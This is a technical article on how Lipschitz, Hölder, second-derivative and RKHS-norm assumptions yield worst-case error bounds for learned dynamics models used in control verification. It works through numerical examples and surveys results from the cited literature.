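# Regularity assumptions behind worst-case error bounds for learned dynamics models

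## What a learned model's error bound needs besides data

A learned dynamics model is a function, fitted to measurements of a physical system, that predicts how the system will change from its present state. Engineers use such models when the equations of motion are missing or too crude, as with friction in a robot's joints. They plan with the model, or use it to check that a controller keeps the machine away from obstacles. The measurements cover only finitely many states, and between them the model can be wrong by any amount. A worst-case error bound is a number that the model's error does not exceed at any state in the region of interest. Deriving one requires a regularity assumption, which is an assumption about how sharply the real system can vary where nobody measured it.

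The function f describes the real system, which control engineers call the plant. It takes a state x (for a pendulum, the angle and the speed), and a control input u if there is one, and returns either the rate of change of the state, ẋ = f(x), or the state one time step later, xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ). The learned model g takes the same inputs and returns the same kind of output. It may be a neural network, a neural ODE (a network that outputs the rate of change, which a numerical solver then integrates) or the mean of a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions). The samples are the states where f was measured. The residual, e = f − g, is the model's error as a function of the state. At a sample, subtracting g from the measured value of f gives the residual, up to measurement noise. At other states the residual is unknown because f is unknown.

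### Why the bound has to hold at every point

A verifier, meaning a program that proves properties of mathematical models, can show that every path of g from a given starting region avoids an obstacle, but that proof covers only g. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard argument for extending the guarantee to the plant. Suppose the residual satisfies |e(x)| ≤ ε at every x in the domain. The plant follows ẋ = f(x) = g(x) + e(x), and along any of its paths e(x) can be treated as a disturbance d(t). The plant's path is then one of the paths of ẋ = g(x) + d(t) with |d(t)| ≤ ε, so proving all of those paths safe proves the plant safe. The same argument works step by step in discrete time. If the plant passes through even one state where the residual exceeds ε, its path may not be among those the verifier checked, and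 the proof no longer covers it.

The size of ε also matters a good deal, because errors compound along a path. *Data-Efficient System Identification via Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2024) shows that if the residual is at most *a*, and the model's output changes by at most γ per unit change of state, then a plant and model that start from the same state are at most (*a*/γ)(e^(γt) − 1) apart at time t. With *a* = 0.01 and γ = 2, the gap can be up to 0.03 after one second and 2 after three.

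When f is a known formula, a computer can check an error bound by search, without assumptions about an unknown function. In *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) give a solver the plant's equations and have it search the whole domain for points where a learned value function, which marks the states from which the system can reach a target, violates its defining equation by more than a set threshold. Mathiesen and colleagues apply the same approach to f − g. They divide the domain into boxes, replace f in each box by its tangent plane plus a certified remainder, and search for a point where the error exceeds ε. An exhaustive search that finds no such point proves the bound. Their method does not strictly need f, only linear functions that enclose it from above and below, but constructing these for an unknown plant requires some assumption about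 it. A survey of the field by Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, calls the mismatch between a fitted model and the true system difficult to quantify.

### A running example

Suppose a plant has one state variable x between 0 and 1, and its dynamics f have been measured without noise at ten evenly spaced values of x from 0.05 to 0.95. A model fitted to these measurements matches f exactly at all ten points, so the residual is zero at every sample.

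A learned model's residual can be zero at every sample and large elsewhere. For example, the residual e(x) = A cos(10πx) is zero at all ten samples for any A, so the measurements are the same whether the model is excellent (A = 0.001) or useless (A = 100). The residual's greatest slope is 10πA, or about 31A, so knowing that its slope never exceeds 1 would rule out any A above 0.032.

### Slope and distance

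A Lipschitz constant bounds how steeply a function can change. A function h has Lipschitz constant L on a domain if |h(y) − h(z)| ≤ L|y − z| for every two points y and z in it. For h(x) = x² on [0, 1], L = 2 works, because |y² − z²| = |y + z||y − z| and y + z is at most 2. On [0, 10] the same function needs L = 20, so the constant depends on the domain. Any larger number also satisfies the definition, and "the Lipschitz constant" means the smallest. Some continuous functions have no Lipschitz constant. The square root has none on [0, 1], because it gets steeper without limit as x approaches 0.

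The covering radius r is the largest distance from any point of the domain to its nearest sample. In the running example, the points farthest from the data are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, each 0.05 from its nearest sample, so r = 0.05. No other placement of ten samples gives a smaller r, because each sample covers an interval of length 2r and the ten intervals must cover a length of 1. The number of samples needed grows quickly with the number of state variables. Keeping every point within 0.05 of a sample in each coordinate takes a hundred samples with two state variables and a million with six.

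Slope and distance together already give a bound. A Lipschitz constant L for the residual caps the error in the running example at 0.05L.

### Kernels, norms and Gaussian processes

The other common assumption replaces slope with a subtler measure of irregularity. It starts from a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that expresses how similar two inputs are. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, give the exponential kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|/h), as one of the standard choices, where the bandwidth h sets the distance over which similarity fades. With h = 0.2, the neighbouring samples 0.45 and 0.55 have similarity 0.61, and the two outermost samples, 0.05 and 0.95, have 0.01. (Formally, a kernel must also be symmetric, and every table of its values over a finite set of points must be a positive semidefinite matrix.)

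Each kernel generates a set of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), made up of all weighted sums of the form c₁k(x, x₁) + … + cₙk(x, xₙ) and the limits of such sums. Every function in the set has an RKHS norm, which for a finite sum is the square root of the double sum of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ). Functions that change quickly have larger norms. For the same exponential kernel with h = 0.2, the smallest norm of a function that equals 1 at both 0.45 and 0.55 is 1.12. If the function must instead equal 1 at 0.45 and −1 at 0.55, the smallest norm is 2.25, and if it must change from 1 to −1 within a distance of 0.01, the smallest norm is 6.4. The norm also limits a function's height. With this kernel, no function of norm 2 exceeds 2 anywhere.

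Under an assumption of this kind, the plant, or the residual, belongs to the RKHS and has a norm of at most B. According to *PACSBO* (2024), a paper on tuning controllers safely, choosing too high a B makes the resulting method overcautious, and choosing too low a B may lead it to try unsafe settings. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) consider a Lipschitz constant much easier to interpret than B. This is understandable, because a Lipschitz constant bounds a slope, which has physical units, whereas a norm of 2.25 means nothing without the kernel and its bandwidth.

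The same kernel can also define a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. The kernel gives the covariance between the values at any two inputs. With mean zero and the kernel above, the value at x = 0.5 has standard deviation 1 before any measurements. After the ten exact measurements, the standard deviation is 0 at each measured input and 0.49 at x = 0.5, halfway between two of them. The updated mean serves as the learned model g, and the updated standard deviation measures its uncertainty.

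Kanagawa and colleagues explain that this 0.49 is also, with no probability involved, the largest error that the mean can make at x = 0.5 if the true function has RKHS norm 1. So a norm bound B caps the error there at 0.49B. The two readings rest on different assumptions. When the RKHS has infinitely many dimensions, as it does for the kernel above, a function drawn at random from the Gaussian process lies outside it with probability one. Kanagawa and colleagues stress that, under suitable conditions, such a draw belongs to a slightly larger RKHS, and that the two approaches do not contradict each other. That is fair for questions such as how fast the mean converges to the truth, but the difference still matters for a worst-case bound, because no finite B is correct for a function outside the space.

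### Average error, high-probability bound, worst-case bound

Suppose the residual in the running example is zero everywhere except for a spike at x = 0.5 that is 0.002 wide at its base and 1 high. Three different statements about the model's accuracy can all be called guarantees, and the spike affects each one differently.

The most familiar measure of a model's error is the average error on test data, usually the mean squared error. Over the whole interval, the spike contributes a mean squared error of only 0.0007. A test set of a hundred random states misses it about 82% of the time, and the measured error is then exactly zero. Yet a plant that moves continuously from 0 to 1 has to pass through the spike. Wei and colleagues trained ordinary neural networks and networks with a built-in limit on slope to model a two-state linear system. The test errors were nearly equal, at 0.00541 and 0.00540,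 but the worst-case bounds were 2.79 and 0.64. For a simulated two-link robot arm, the test errors agreed to three digits, and the bounds were 4.70 and 0.95. The bounds differ because they grow with the steepness of the network, which an average over test points barely reflects. The larger bounds do not show that the ordinary networks were wrong by that much anywhere, only that errors that large could not be ruled out. All of these bounds also depend on a Lipschitz constant for the plant, which Wei and colleagues estimated from the same data on the assumption that the samples were dense enough.

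A high-probability error bound holds at every point at once, except for a small chance of failure. For Gaussian-process models, Fiedler and colleagues state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true function lies within βσ(x) of the mean at every x, where σ is the standard deviation and β is a scaling factor. The probability comes from the measurement noise, so if the whole experiment were repeated many times with δ = 0.01, the true function would leave the band somewhere in at most about one repetition in a hundred. The calculation of β also assumes the norm bound B, and δ does not include the possibility that B is wrong.

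Samari and colleagues describe another probabilistic guarantee that is easy to mistake for this one. The scenario approach draws random samples and solves an optimisation problem that enforces a condition only at those samples. It then concludes, with high confidence, that the condition fails on no more than a small fraction of the state space, as measured by the sampling distribution. The approach needs no Lipschitz constant, and for a problem with two variables, only about 5,000 samples give a failure fraction below 1% with confidence 1 − 10⁻¹⁰. But the spike occupies only 0.2% of the interval, so such a guarantee can be true while the spike is there. Samari and colleagues likewise note that the guarantee can hold despite rare but critical violations.

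A worst-case bound holds at every point, for every function that satisfies the regularity assumption. It involves no probability if the samples cover the domain by design and any noise has a known limit. If the samples are random, the bound comes with a confidence level, because a random draw might leave a hole in the coverage. The spike has a slope of 1,000, so it violates an assumption that the residual's slope never exceeds 1. If the real plant has such a spike anyway, the proof is still valid, but the bound is wrong for that plant.

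### Which function the constant belongs to

Papers differ in whether they place the assumption on the vector field (f as a rate of change), the one-step map (f as the next state) or the residual. The constants for these functions can differ widely. In the linear system of Wei and colleagues, ẋ₁ = −0.2x₁ + 2x₂ and ẋ₂ = −2x₁ − 0.2x₂, the vector field has a Lipschitz constant of √(0.2² + 2²) = 2.01 per second. When the system is sampled every hundredth of a second, as in their recordings, the one-step map has a constant of 0.998. The second constant is not very informative, because the next state is nearly the present state over a short step, so nearly any smooth system has a one-step constant close to 1.

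The residual's Lipschitz constant depends on the model as much as on the plant. If a linear model of the same system has coefficients that are all 5% too large, the residual's constant is 0.10 for the vector field and roughly 0.001 for the one-step map. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020) work with the residual directly in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*. Their one-dimensional example has a curved plant and a straight-line model. The residual's constant is 0.19 on the interval from −1 to 2, and they warn that it can be larger outside that interval.

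If we know only Lipschitz constants K for the plant and γ for the model, we can bound the residual's constant by K + γ, since in the worst case the two functions slope in opposite directions. For the linear system and a network with γ = 2.01, this bound is 4.02, about forty times the residual's constant of 0.10 with the slightly wrong linear model. A good fit tends to make the residual's true constant small, but we can't use that smaller value without knowing it, and the data show the residual only at the samples.

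## Proofs from a limit on slope

The basic proof takes two lines. Let x be any state and xᵢ any sample. By the triangle inequality, |e(x)| is at most |e(xᵢ)| + |e(x) − e(xᵢ)|, and if the residual has Lipschitz constant L, the second term is at most L|x − xᵢ|. So

|e(x)| ≤ |e(xᵢ)| + L|x − xᵢ|.

This holds for every sample, so we can use the one that makes the right-hand side smallest, usually the nearest. No state is farther than r from its nearest sample, so the error anywhere in the domain is at most Lr plus the largest error at a sample. If the measurements of f have noise of at most c, the errors we compute at the samples can be off by up to c, so we add c to the bound. With several state variables, the bars stand for the length of a vector and the proof is the same.

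In the running example, where the residual is zero at all ten samples and r = 0.05, a constant of L = 2 gives a bound of 0.10. No smaller bound follows from the same information. The function whose value at x is L times the distance from x to the nearest sample has Lipschitz constant L, is zero at every sample, and reaches Lr at the point farthest from the data. In the running example, it is a zigzag that touches zero ten times and peaks at 0.10. A plant equal to g plus this zigzag would produce exactly the same measurements as a plant equal to g.

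### The residual's slope or the plant's

If only K for the plant and γ for the model are known, K + γ can replace L. With K = 2 and γ = 1.9, the bound in the running example becomes 3.9 × 0.05 = 0.195, nearly twice the earlier bound.

The residual's own constant gives a tighter bound because a good model slopes the same way as the plant, so the two slopes mostly cancel in the subtraction. But the smaller constant is much harder to defend. An engineer who knows the masses and springs of a machine can argue for a value of K, but cannot tell from them how steep the residual is, because the residual also depends on training. Retraining the network from another random start gives a different residual. The training data do not help either. In the running example, the residual's slope between any two training points is zero.

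L also has a lower bound. The plant is the model plus the residual, so K (taken as the smallest valid constant) is at most γ + L, and L is at least K − γ. A model much flatter than the plant therefore can't have a flat residual. Wei and colleagues saw this in practice in their linear system, where networks with γ far below K fitted the data badly.

### Envelopes, and the best guess between them

Adding γ is also unnecessary because g is a known function that we can evaluate anywhere, so only f needs bounding. If the measurement yᵢ is within c of f(xᵢ) at each sample, then f(x) is at most yᵢ + c + K|x − xᵢ| and at least yᵢ − c − K|x − xᵢ| for every i. The upper envelope at x is the smallest of these upper limits over all samples, and the lower envelope is the largest of the lower limits.

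Suppose K = 2 and the noise-free measurements at 0.45 and 0.55 are 0.30 and 0.40. At x = 0.5 each sample is 0.05 away, so f(0.5) is at most 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40 and at least 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. The half-width of this interval is 0.05, which is half of Kr, because the average slope between the samples is half the limit. In general, the half-width between neighbours a distance h apart is at most (Kh − Δ)/2, where Δ is the absolute difference between their values. If Δ = Kh, f must be a straight line between the samples, so we know it exactly there. Noise of up to 0.01 in each measurement would widen the interval in the example to at most 0.29 to 0.41.

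The midpoint of the envelopes is the best worst-case estimate of the plant. Each envelope has Lipschitz constant K and agrees with every measurement to within c, so the plant could coincide with either one. The true value at any x may therefore be at either end of the interval between them, and predicting the midpoint minimizes the largest possible error, which is half the gap. The midpoint function also has Lipschitz constant K, as the plant is assumed to. These results require that the lower envelope is nowhere above the upper one. Otherwise, no function with constant K fits the data to within c, and either K or c is too small. Milanese and Novara worked with these envelopes in 2004 under the name set membership identification, Beliakov in 2006 as Lipschitz interpolation, and Calliess in 2014 as kinky inference.

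In this example, f(0.5) is between 0.30 and 0.40, so a neural network that predicts 0.37 at x = 0.5 is wrong by at most 0.07. This envelope bound is never larger than (K + γ)r, which is 0.195 here. However, the envelope bound varies from point to point, and finding its largest value for a neural network requires searching the whole domain, whereas computing (K + γ)r takes one multiplication.

### Networks with a known slope

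Wei and colleagues use the simple multiplication and work on making γ small. They cover the domain with balls of radius rᵢ centered on the samples xᵢ, and prove that the network's error is at most c plus the largest value of |eᵢ| + (K + γ)rᵢ over the samples. Here eᵢ is the network's error on the i-th measurement. The proof applies the triangle inequality in each ball.

They know γ because of how they build the network. No layer can increase the distance between two inputs. Training adjusts unconstrained matrices, and the Cayley transform converts these into weight matrices A and B with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I, which is the condition for not increasing distances. A chain of such layers can't increase distances either, so γ is the scaling at the network's input times a factor that the designer chooses.

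To compute the bound, they cut the domain into boxes. For each box they take the samples inside it, or the nearest few if it is empty. For each of these samples, they add the network's error there to (K + γ) times the distance from the sample to the farthest corner of the box. The smallest of these sums bounds the error in that box, and the largest box bound holds for the whole domain. They treat the measurements as exact in this computation, so c drops out, although their simulated measurements were noisy.

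The experiments also include networks trained with a penalty on steepness instead of a built-in limit. The penalty was unreliable. On the linear system, the penalised networks had constants of about 14, against 19 for ordinary networks and 2.01 for networks with the built-in limit. With boxes 0.05 wide, the error bounds were 1.85, 2.36 and 0.51 respectively. On the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear test system, the penalised networks were steeper than the ordinary ones (17.2 against 5.3) and had a larger error bound (2.94 against 1.10). The built-in limit gave a bound of 0.90.

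The linear plant's speed is exactly 2.01 times its distance from the origin. Within a quarter of a unit of the origin, the bound of 0.51 is therefore larger than the plant's speed, so it doesn't determine which way the plant is moving.

The result is worse for the robot arm, where the network learns only the acceleration due to friction and its best bound is 0.83. Friction is zero when the joints are still. With the estimate K ≈ 0.59 and both joint speeds limited to 0.1, the friction term can't exceed 0.59 × 0.1√2, or about 0.083. So a model that predicts no friction has a worst-case error of at most about a tenth of the trained network's bound. The trained network's error is probably much smaller than its bound, but γ is 2.55, more than four times K, and the formula uses the full value of γ whether or not the network is ever that steep.

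### A domain built from the data

Knuth and colleagues use the residual's own constant, and they do not fix the region of interest in advance. Their plant f takes a state and an input and returns the next state, so a sample is a state-input pair. They keep the training samples where the model's error is not unusually large and draw a ball of radius r around each. The union of these balls, D, is the trusted domain. Inside it the error is at most

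ε = Lb + e_T,

where b is the covering radius of the kept samples within D and e_T is the largest error at any of them. In their one-dimensional example this comes to 0.192 × 0.363 + 0.116 = 0.186. Over 60% of it is training error, so more samples would not help much there without a better fit.

The bound applies only inside D, so a planner has to use the model to keep the plant there. If it plans through points at least ε inside the edge of D, a plant within ε of its predicted state is still in D. Checking this margin directly would mean showing that several balls together cover the ball of radius ε around the planned point, which is difficult in general. Knuth and colleagues avoid this by requiring L < 1 and r > e_T/(1 − L). The second condition rearranges to r > Lr + e_T, and since b is at most r, r > ε. Any point within r − ε of a single sample then has its whole ε-ball inside that sample's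 ball, so the planner only has to check one distance. With the numbers above, r has to exceed 0.144, and at r = 0.363 every point within 0.177 of a sample has the required margin.

The procedure for finding r starts with a small value, builds D, estimates L on it, computes ε, and repeats with a larger r until r exceeds ε. It estimates L by fitting a distribution to the steepest slopes observed in extra samples, and it fails if L reaches 1. Values below 1 are realistic because f covers only one short step.

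Errors can still add up along a path that stays in D. To prevent this, the proof requires a model in which the input enters linearly, with at least as many inputs as states. At each step, the controller solves for an input that would take the model from the plant's actual state to the next planned state. The plant then lands within ε of the planned state every time, so the error no longer grows. One step of the proof looks loose because the corrected input differs from the planned one. The state-input pair that the controller applies can therefore be more than ε from the planned pair, while a margin of ε allows only for the shift in state.

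Knuth and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a plant with two states and two inputs, training on 9,000 samples from an L-shaped region and planning between 70 pairs of start and goal. The largest departure from any plan was 0.199, just inside the bound of ε = 0.215. Without the corrections, the plant's largest departure averaged 12.8, and with corrections but a planner that ignored D, it averaged 8.7, so the method needs both the corrections and D. On a simulated quadrotor with six states and six inputs, ε was 0.134 and the largest departure was about 0.01. The nine million training samples for the quadrotor amount to fewer than four values along each of the twelve axes, but the bound is still small because the estimated L is only about 0.22, for a short time step and a model that already contains part of the true equations.

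### Proving a property without a model

The same inequality applies to functions other than the residual. Samari and colleagues focus on methods that prove properties of the plant directly from samples, without a learned model. A common tool is the barrier certificate, a function B of the state that is low wherever the system can start, is high in the unsafe region, and never increases from one step to the next. If such a function exists, the system can't get from the start to the unsafe region. The last condition is B(f(x)) − B(x) ≤ 0 for every x, which involves the unknown f at infinitely many points.

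The method checks the condition at finitely many sampled states. Let h(x) be the quantity that must be at most zero at every state x. We run the plant for one step from each sample xᵢ, which lets us compute h(xᵢ) for any candidate function B. An optimiser then chooses the coefficients of B to minimise the largest sampled value, μ. If h has Lipschitz constant L and every state is within distance r of a sample, then h(x) is at most μ + Lr, so μ + Lr ≤ 0 proves the condition at every state. The scenario approach, by contrast, allows the condition to fail on some fraction of the state space. If the optimised μ does not satisfy this inequality, one needs more samples or another form of B.

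If B has slope at most b and the plant has slope at most K, then h(x) = B(f(x)) − B(x) has slope at most L = b(K + 1). For b = 1, K = 2 and the ten samples of the running example, B has to fall by at least Lr = 0.15 at every sample. If the plant has a resting state, where f(x) = x, the check fails however many samples we take. B doesn't change at the resting state, so it can't fall by as much as Lr at a sample closer than r to that state.

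*Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) uses a condition that avoids this. The method searches for a function W that is zero or negative on the safe set and satisfies W(f(x)) ≤ sW(x), where s is a non-negative number that can differ from region to region. A resting state with W = −1 and s = 0.1 meets the condition by a margin of 0.9.

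They connect the samples into triangles (or their higher-dimensional counterparts) and make W linear on each one. For any point x in a triangle whose longest side is c, the next state f(x) is within Kc of each corner's next state. W(f(x)) therefore exceeds the value of W at each corner's next state by at most bKc, where b limits the slope of W. Because W is linear on the triangle, sW(x) is a weighted average of its values at the corners. So if W(f(x)) + bKc < sW(x) holds at the corners, the original condition holds throughout the triangle.

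Since c is specific to each triangle, the samples only need to be dense where the condition is tight, typically near the edge of the safe set. Strong and colleagues' nonlinear example has K = 4.05 and 10,201 samples in two dimensions, and Kc is 0.115. For a linear system, they also tried starting from a coarse grid and adding samples where they were needed. That run used 453 samples, compared with 441 for an even grid, so it doesn't show that this approach needs fewer samples. They acknowledge that, because of the margin, the method can't certify a set if some point on its edge moves to another point on the edge.

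### What the samples cost

A million samples, ten values for each of six state variables, are too few for a bound of 0.10. The center of a grid cell is 0.05√6 = 0.12 from the nearest sample in a straight line, so L = 2 gives a bound of 0.245. Reaching 0.10 takes 25 values per coordinate, or 244 million samples. A better arrangement than a grid can reduce this, but not below 12 million, because a six-dimensional ball of radius 0.05 has a volume of only 8 × 10⁻⁸. Halving the bound multiplies the number of samples by 64. Each input adds a dimension as well. Because of the zigzag function, no method that relies on a Lipschitz constant alone can avoid these sample requirements.

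A loose constant L also increases the number of samples needed, which grows like Lⁿ in n dimensions. In *Data-Driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates*, Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021) verify that a heated room, modelled with one state variable, stays below 28°C for three steps of five minutes. Their constant, 2,160, comes from a formula that covers every quadratic barrier the optimiser might return, and it leads to 1,018,779 samples. Because the room is subject to random disturbances, each sample needs 4,445 runs. The total is about 4.5 billion runs, which only a simulator can provide.

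Their final barrier is 0.0872x² − 2.1528x + 11.9027. Its slope never exceeds 3.1 between 17 and 30 degrees. If the room's own slope is at most 1, as they assume, the conditions change by at most about 6 per degree, some 350 times less than 2,160. With a constant of 6, about 3,000 samples would have been enough. But the number of samples must be fixed before the optimiser uses them to choose the barrier, so the constant for that barrier isn't yet available. With two state variables and the same constant and margin, the count would be around 73 billion.

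### Other limits on variation

A single slope limit for the whole domain must be at least as large as the steepest slope anywhere in it. The nonlinear plant of Strong and colleagues has a slope of about 4 in the corner of its domain but only about 0.5 near the origin. Using a separate limit for each region can reduce the number of samples needed. If the residual in the running example has a slope of at most 2 between 0.8 and 1 and at most 0.2 elsewhere, three samples at 0.4, 0.85 and 0.95 give the same bound of 0.10 as the original ten. But the user has to know a valid limit for each region and where each region ends. If the steep part starts at 0.7 instead of 0.8, the bound is no longer valid.

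Some functions with no Lipschitz constant, such as the square root near zero, are still Hölder continuous, meaning that |f(y) − f(z)| ≤ C|y − z|^α for some C and some α between 0 and 1. For the square root, C = 1 and α = ½ work. The proof and the envelopes still hold with the distance raised to the power α, so the running example's bound becomes √0.05 ≈ 0.22. We now have to know both C and α, and the bound improves slowly as samples are added. With α = ½, halving the bound takes four times as many samples in one dimension and 4,096 times as many in six.

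A limit M on the second derivative gives a much tighter bound where the plant is smooth. Suppose the residual e is zero at two neighbouring samples p and q, a distance h apart, and its second derivative stays between −M and M. The parabola (M/2)(x − p)(q − x) is also zero at both samples and has second derivative −M. The parabola minus e therefore has a second derivative of at most zero, so it is concave, and a concave function that is zero at both ends can't be negative in between. This means e is never above the parabola. The same argument applied to −e shows that e is never below the parabola's mirror image. The parabola's highest value is Mh²/8, so |e| is at most Mh²/8 between the samples.

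With h = 0.1 and M = 20, the bound is 0.025, a quarter of the bound from L = 2, and halving the spacing divides it by four instead of two. The bound holds only between samples. At x = 0, which has samples on one side only, the error can be three times as large, 0.075. Ten evenly spaced samples from 0 to 1 inclusive avoid this problem and give a bound of 0.031 throughout.

In more dimensions, bounding the second derivative can tighten the error bound considerably. Suppose a model of Strong and colleagues' nonlinear plant interpolates linearly between the measurements on each triangle. The slope limit K = 4.05 bounds the model's error by 0.115 on their grid of 10,201 samples. The plant's second derivative is below M = 6 in every direction, so a Taylor expansion around x bounds the error on the same grid by Mc²/2, or 0.0024. With this second bound, 256 samples would be enough to guarantee an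 error of at most 0.115.

But using M requires more knowledge about the plant than using K. A cable that goes slack has a finite slope everywhere but no second derivative at the point where it tightens. The model matters too. A piecewise linear network, such as a ReLU network, has kinks, so its residual has no M even if the plant does, unless all the kinks are at samples.

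## Proofs from a bound on the RKHS norm

A bound on the RKHS norm can replace the slope limit. Suppose that the plant f belongs to the RKHS of a kernel k that we have chosen, that its norm is at most B, and that we have measured it without noise at x₁, …, xₙ. Of all the functions in the space that pass through the measurements, let s be the one with the smallest norm. Then at every state x

|f(x) − s(x)| ≤ P(x)·√(B² − ‖s‖²).

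Here ‖s‖ is the norm of s, and P(x) is the power function, which depends on the kernel and the sample locations but not on the measured values.

### Why the bound holds

An RKHS has an inner product ⟨h₁, h₂⟩, which works like the dot product of two vectors, and the norm is the length it defines, ‖h‖² = ⟨h, h⟩. Fixing one input of the kernel at x gives a function k(·, x), and the inner product of any h in the space with this function is h(x). The whole proof depends on being able to treat function values geometrically, as inner products.

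The function s is a weighted sum of k(·, x₁), …, k(·, xₙ), whose weights we find by solving n linear equations. Let d = f − s. Since f and s agree at every sample, d(xᵢ) = ⟨d, k(·, xᵢ)⟩ = 0 for every i, so d is orthogonal to each term of the sum and hence to s. Pythagoras' theorem then gives ‖f‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖d‖², and because ‖f‖ is at most B, ‖d‖² is at most B² − ‖s‖².

It remains to turn the length of d into its height at x. P(x) is the largest value at x of any function with norm 1 that is zero at all samples. Since d is zero at all samples, |d(x)| ≤ P(x)‖d‖, which completes the proof. To compute P(x), we subtract from k(·, x) its best approximation by a weighted sum of the functions k(·, xᵢ) and take the length of what is left over:

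P(x)² = k(x, x) − kₓᵀK⁻¹kₓ.

In this section, K is the n-by-n matrix of kernel values between samples, not the plant's slope limit, and kₓ is the list of kernel values between x and each sample. Scaling the left-over function to norm √(B² − ‖s‖²) and adding it to s gives a function of norm exactly B that fits every measurement and lies as far from s at x as the error bound permits. Any smaller error bound would therefore be wrong for some allowed plant.

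Maddalena, Scharnhorst and Jones (2020), in *Deterministic error bounds for kernel-based learning techniques under bounded noise*, give another proof. If we measured f at one more state x, the squared norm of the smallest-norm function through the data would rise by (f(x) − s(x))²/P(x)². This increase is zero if f(x) = s(x) and grows with the difference between them. The total can never exceed B², so B limits how far f(x) can be from s(x).

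For example, suppose that the kernel is exponential with bandwidth 1, k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|), and that f(0.45) = 0.3 and f(0.55) = −0.3. The smallest norm of a function with these two values is 1.38, so B = 1 is impossible. With B = 1.5, the error of s at x = 0.5 is at most 0.13. The more common bound P(x)B, which omits ‖s‖², gives 0.34.

### The running example

In the running example, the residual is zero at ten samples from 0.05 to 0.95. The smallest-norm function that is zero at these samples is zero everywhere, so a residual with RKHS norm at most B satisfies |e(x)| ≤ P(x)B.

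With the kernel exp(−|x − y|), only the nearest sample on each side of x affects P(x). Midway between two samples, the similarity to each neighbour is e^(−0.05) = 0.951, and the neighbours' similarity to each other is e^(−0.1) = 0.905. Then kₓᵀK⁻¹kₓ = 2 × 0.905/(1 + 0.905) = 0.950, so P² = 0.050 and P = √tanh(0.05) ≈ 0.22. At x = 0, only one side has a sample, so P = √(1 − e^(−0.1)) ≈ 0.31. For B = 1, the residual is at most 0.22 midway between samples and 0.31 at the ends of the interval. Spreading the ten samples evenly from 0 to 1 inclusive lowers the largest bound to 0.24.

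Halving these bounds takes four times as many samples, because P is about √(h/2) midway between samples a distance h apart. A function in this space with norm 1 can change by nearly √(2|x − y|) between nearby points x and y, and some functions in the space have no Lipschitz constant. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) cites a lemma that a norm bound implies a Lipschitz constant if the kernel is continuously differentiable. The lemma doesn't apply here because the exponential kernel has a kink at x = y.

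The smoother kernel k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²) gives a much smaller P. The two nearest samples alone bring P below 0.0036 midway between them, more than sixty times less than 0.22, and the other eight samples reduce it further. But this kernel's RKHS contains only analytic functions, which are determined everywhere by their values on any small interval. The dynamics of a plant with a cable that goes slack are not analytic, so no finite B is correct for them. The choice of kernel is therefore part of the regularity assumption, and here it changes the bound far more than doubling B would.

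### Bounding the error of any fitted model

The learned model g need not be s. If B bounds the plant's norm, then

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ |g(x) − s(x)| + P(x)·√(B² − ‖s‖²),

and we can compute every term on the right, even if g is a neural network outside the RKHS. With measurements of 0.30 at x = 0.45 and 0.40 at x = 0.55, B = 1 and the exponential kernel, s(0.5) is 0.35 and f(0.5) is within 0.20 of it. A network that predicts 0.37 there is wrong by at most 0.22.

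Alternatively, we can assume a norm bound for the residual and apply the theorem to the differences yᵢ − g(xᵢ). Koller and colleagues do this with a known physics-based model as g, fitting a Gaussian process to the differences. They fix g before collecting the data, so the residual is a fixed function. If g is a network trained on the same data, the residual and its norm change with every retraining, as the residual's slope does.

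The residual f − g also has to belong to the RKHS, and it does not if the plant f is in the space and g is not. A ReLU network on an interval belongs to the RKHS of the exponential kernel, but not to that of exp(−(x − y)²) unless its output is zero everywhere on the interval. If g is s, the residual is d, which is in the RKHS and whose norm is at most the plant's, so a bound B on the plant's norm also holds for the residual's. A bound on the plant's slope may not hold for the residual, because the residual of a fitted model can be steeper than the plant.

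### Measurements with bounded noise

Suppose now that each measurement can be off by up to c. Interpolating the noisy values would make the model fit the noise, so Maddalena and colleagues use kernel ridge regression, which minimises the average squared misfit plus a multiple of the model's squared norm. Their error bound is the sum of three terms. The first is the noise-free bound, with ‖s‖² replaced by the smallest value it could have when the noise is at most c. The second is the largest error the noise can cause through the model's weights, and the third is the bias from smoothing.

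In the running example without smoothing, the weights at x = 0.5 are just under one half on each neighbour and zero elsewhere. Noise of up to 0.01 therefore adds just under 0.01 to the bound, which rises from 0.22 to 0.23 when B = 1.

Bounding the noise and plant errors separately and adding them can make the interval slightly too wide, because the worst noise and the worst plant may not fit the same data. *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Scharnhorst, Maddalena and colleagues, 2021) instead computes the highest value that any allowed function can take at x. There are infinitely many such functions, but the paper proves that only the values at the n samples and at x matter. The problem is then to choose those n + 1 values so that the value at x is as large as possible, subject to two conditions: each sample value is within c of its measurement, and the smallest-norm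 function through all n + 1 values has norm at most B. This is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software solves reliably. Minimising the value at x instead gives the lower bound. The two bounds correspond to the upper and lower envelopes for a slope limit, and no valid interval can be narrower.

For the measurements of 0.30 and 0.40 with c = 0.01, B = 1 and the exponential kernel, the exact interval for f(0.5) is 0.136 to 0.561. The bound of Maddalena and colleagues gives 0.135 to 0.564. The exact interval is only slightly narrower here, and computing it requires solving two optimisation problems for every state x.

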